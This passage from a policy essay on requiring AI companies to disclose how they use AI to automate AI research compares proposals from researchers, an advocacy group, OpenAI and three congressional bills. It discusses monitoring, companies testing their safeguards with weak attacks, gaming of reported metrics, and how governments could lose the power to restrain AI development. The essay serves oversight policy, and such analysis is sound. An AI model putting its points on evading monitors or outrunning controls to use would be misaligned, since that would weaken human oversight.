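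Reports on safeguards are the easiest to make misleading without saying anything false. A company can test its monitoring system with a few weak attacks and truthfully report that none worked. To check such a report, outsiders would have to design their own attacks, as David Rein of METR did at Anthropic.

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report over a section in a system card, because companies publish a card only when they release a model, and the card may leave out research that did not contribute to that model. Another proposal they cite would tie the length of each report to how much the risk had grown, so a company with little new to say could mostly confirm its previous report.

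### Proposals from an advocacy group and from OpenAI

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal would give Washington a closer look at AI's role while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shaped the government's relationship with developers. A direct duty to disclose would apply even to a company that had assessed no risk from internal use and so had nothing to summarise under the state laws.

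OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, is a blueprint for federal law that would apply to OpenAI itself. It says policymakers have little visibility into recursive self-improvement, which it calls potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the next decade. Developers would share measurements of their progress towards recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements, along with each developer's most capable internal deployments, its security and its monitoring of its own models.

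CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff. It could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The company would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. California would be worse off if the federal duties were weaker in practice, and the duty to report incidents might be. The blueprint asks for reports on incidents "involving deployed models", and OpenAI could have argued that the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was not deployed.

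### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures than OpenAI suggested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
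|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status on December 4, 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block |
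| Tests before internal use | Not a stated feature | Not a stated feature | Yes |

FRONTIER has changed the most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the July version as a way to set national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Its requirements, including audits and incident reports, depended on the developer's size. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the revised version.

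Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The MONITOR Act assigns testing to outside organisations and requires approval before a company releases a model. The approval requirement helps less with models that a company intends to keep for its own research.

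The SAFE draft is the best suited to monitoring AI R&D automation. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before staff put them to use, without waiting for a release or a quarterly report. Because they would be there every day, they could also notice changes that nobody thought to report. But they would need access to the company's records as well as its models, and working so closely with one company would raise the risk of regulatory capture.

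The draft would also let CAISI act on the information by making companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them, and keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce, though. If it were set at twice the historical rate, METR's figures for Anthropic would put the company well under or well over it, depending on the analysis. A limit on computing power or a minimum level of human review would be easier to enforce.

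Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that AI can handle would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

None of the three is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but SAFE has only one Republican backer. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

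### Racing, gaming and cost

Disclosure could speed up the AI race it is meant to help governments manage. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reports moving more of its computing power into automated research, rivals may do the same. Ding's model of safety warnings predicts a similar reaction, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions.

OpenAI suggests that secrecy can also have this effect, because a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition. A laboratory that believes its rival is a year ahead may race harder than one that knows the gap is a month. There is little evidence about which effect is stronger. Officials can avoid most of the problem by receiving the detailed figures in confidence and publishing rougher ones later.

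Companies will also adapt to whatever officials measure. If regulators track the share of changes that people review, a company can reach 100% by rushing its reviewers. The best models may be close to the maximum score on the research benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues recommend, in which case a large improvement would barely change their scores. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company will excuse its weak rules by pointing to a rival with weaker ones. Officials would be harder to fool if they could inspect a random sample of the underlying records instead of receiving only percentages.

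Small firms could fairly complain if they had to do the same paperwork as OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process, but they do not estimate that cost. Later reports should be cheap for developers that already write system cards, but many small firms do not write them.

Exempting firms by revenue would miss well-funded laboratories with no product, a gap that SB 53 also has. A company's use of AI for research is a better basis for exemptions. At OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year uses $600,000 of AI at list prices. A company with dozens of such researchers can afford to pay someone to write four reports a year.

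### Is it too early for a mandate?

There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a law that required a particular measure now might commit companies to reporting the wrong number for years. OpenAI's blueprint says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI should take on new duties only as it gains the staff and authority to carry them out. Even with unusual access to Anthropic, METR could not say with much confidence whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled.

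OpenAI also benefits from delay, since it would be one of the first companies to face the duties. Its argument for delay applies much more to measures than to records. Congress could require companies to keep logs of what their agents do, who reviews the work and how much computing it uses, and leave CAISI to decide later how to analyse them. If companies don't keep those records now, nobody will be able to reconstruct how automation grew during 2027. Experts are also more likely to find a good measure if they have data from several companies to test it on.

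### Knowledge without the power to act

Other critics think disclosure is too weak a requirement. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Encode AI said transparency would fall short without binding federal standards. They called for mandatory independent examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes how governments could become unable to restrain AI development, even if they later decided they had to. It implies that knowing about a danger is of little use to a government that can no longer act on it, though disclosure is not the paper's main subject.

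Barnett's argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor, while running the finished model takes only a few. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, anyone with access can copy the weights. It may then be impossible to prove to another country that every copy is gone, so a report that arrives after training could be too late.

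Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 in a year at the low estimate, or fewer than 2,000 at the high one. Governments could try to slow this by restricting research, and might check compliance by interviewing the relatively few people able to advance the frontier. Interviews would work much less well if AI did the research. Companies also have strong incentives to build models that can do AI research, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that could directly cause a catastrophe.

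Barnett therefore wants governments to preserve the option to restrain AI development before they know whether they will need it. The system he describes would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips.

Barnett is right that a report cannot stop a training run. But governments already have some power. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. Officials with that power and poor information could halt a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one. Barnett's system would also need a great deal of information. If a model could already automate AI research, inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary use on the chips running it, or confirm that those chips ran only approved models.
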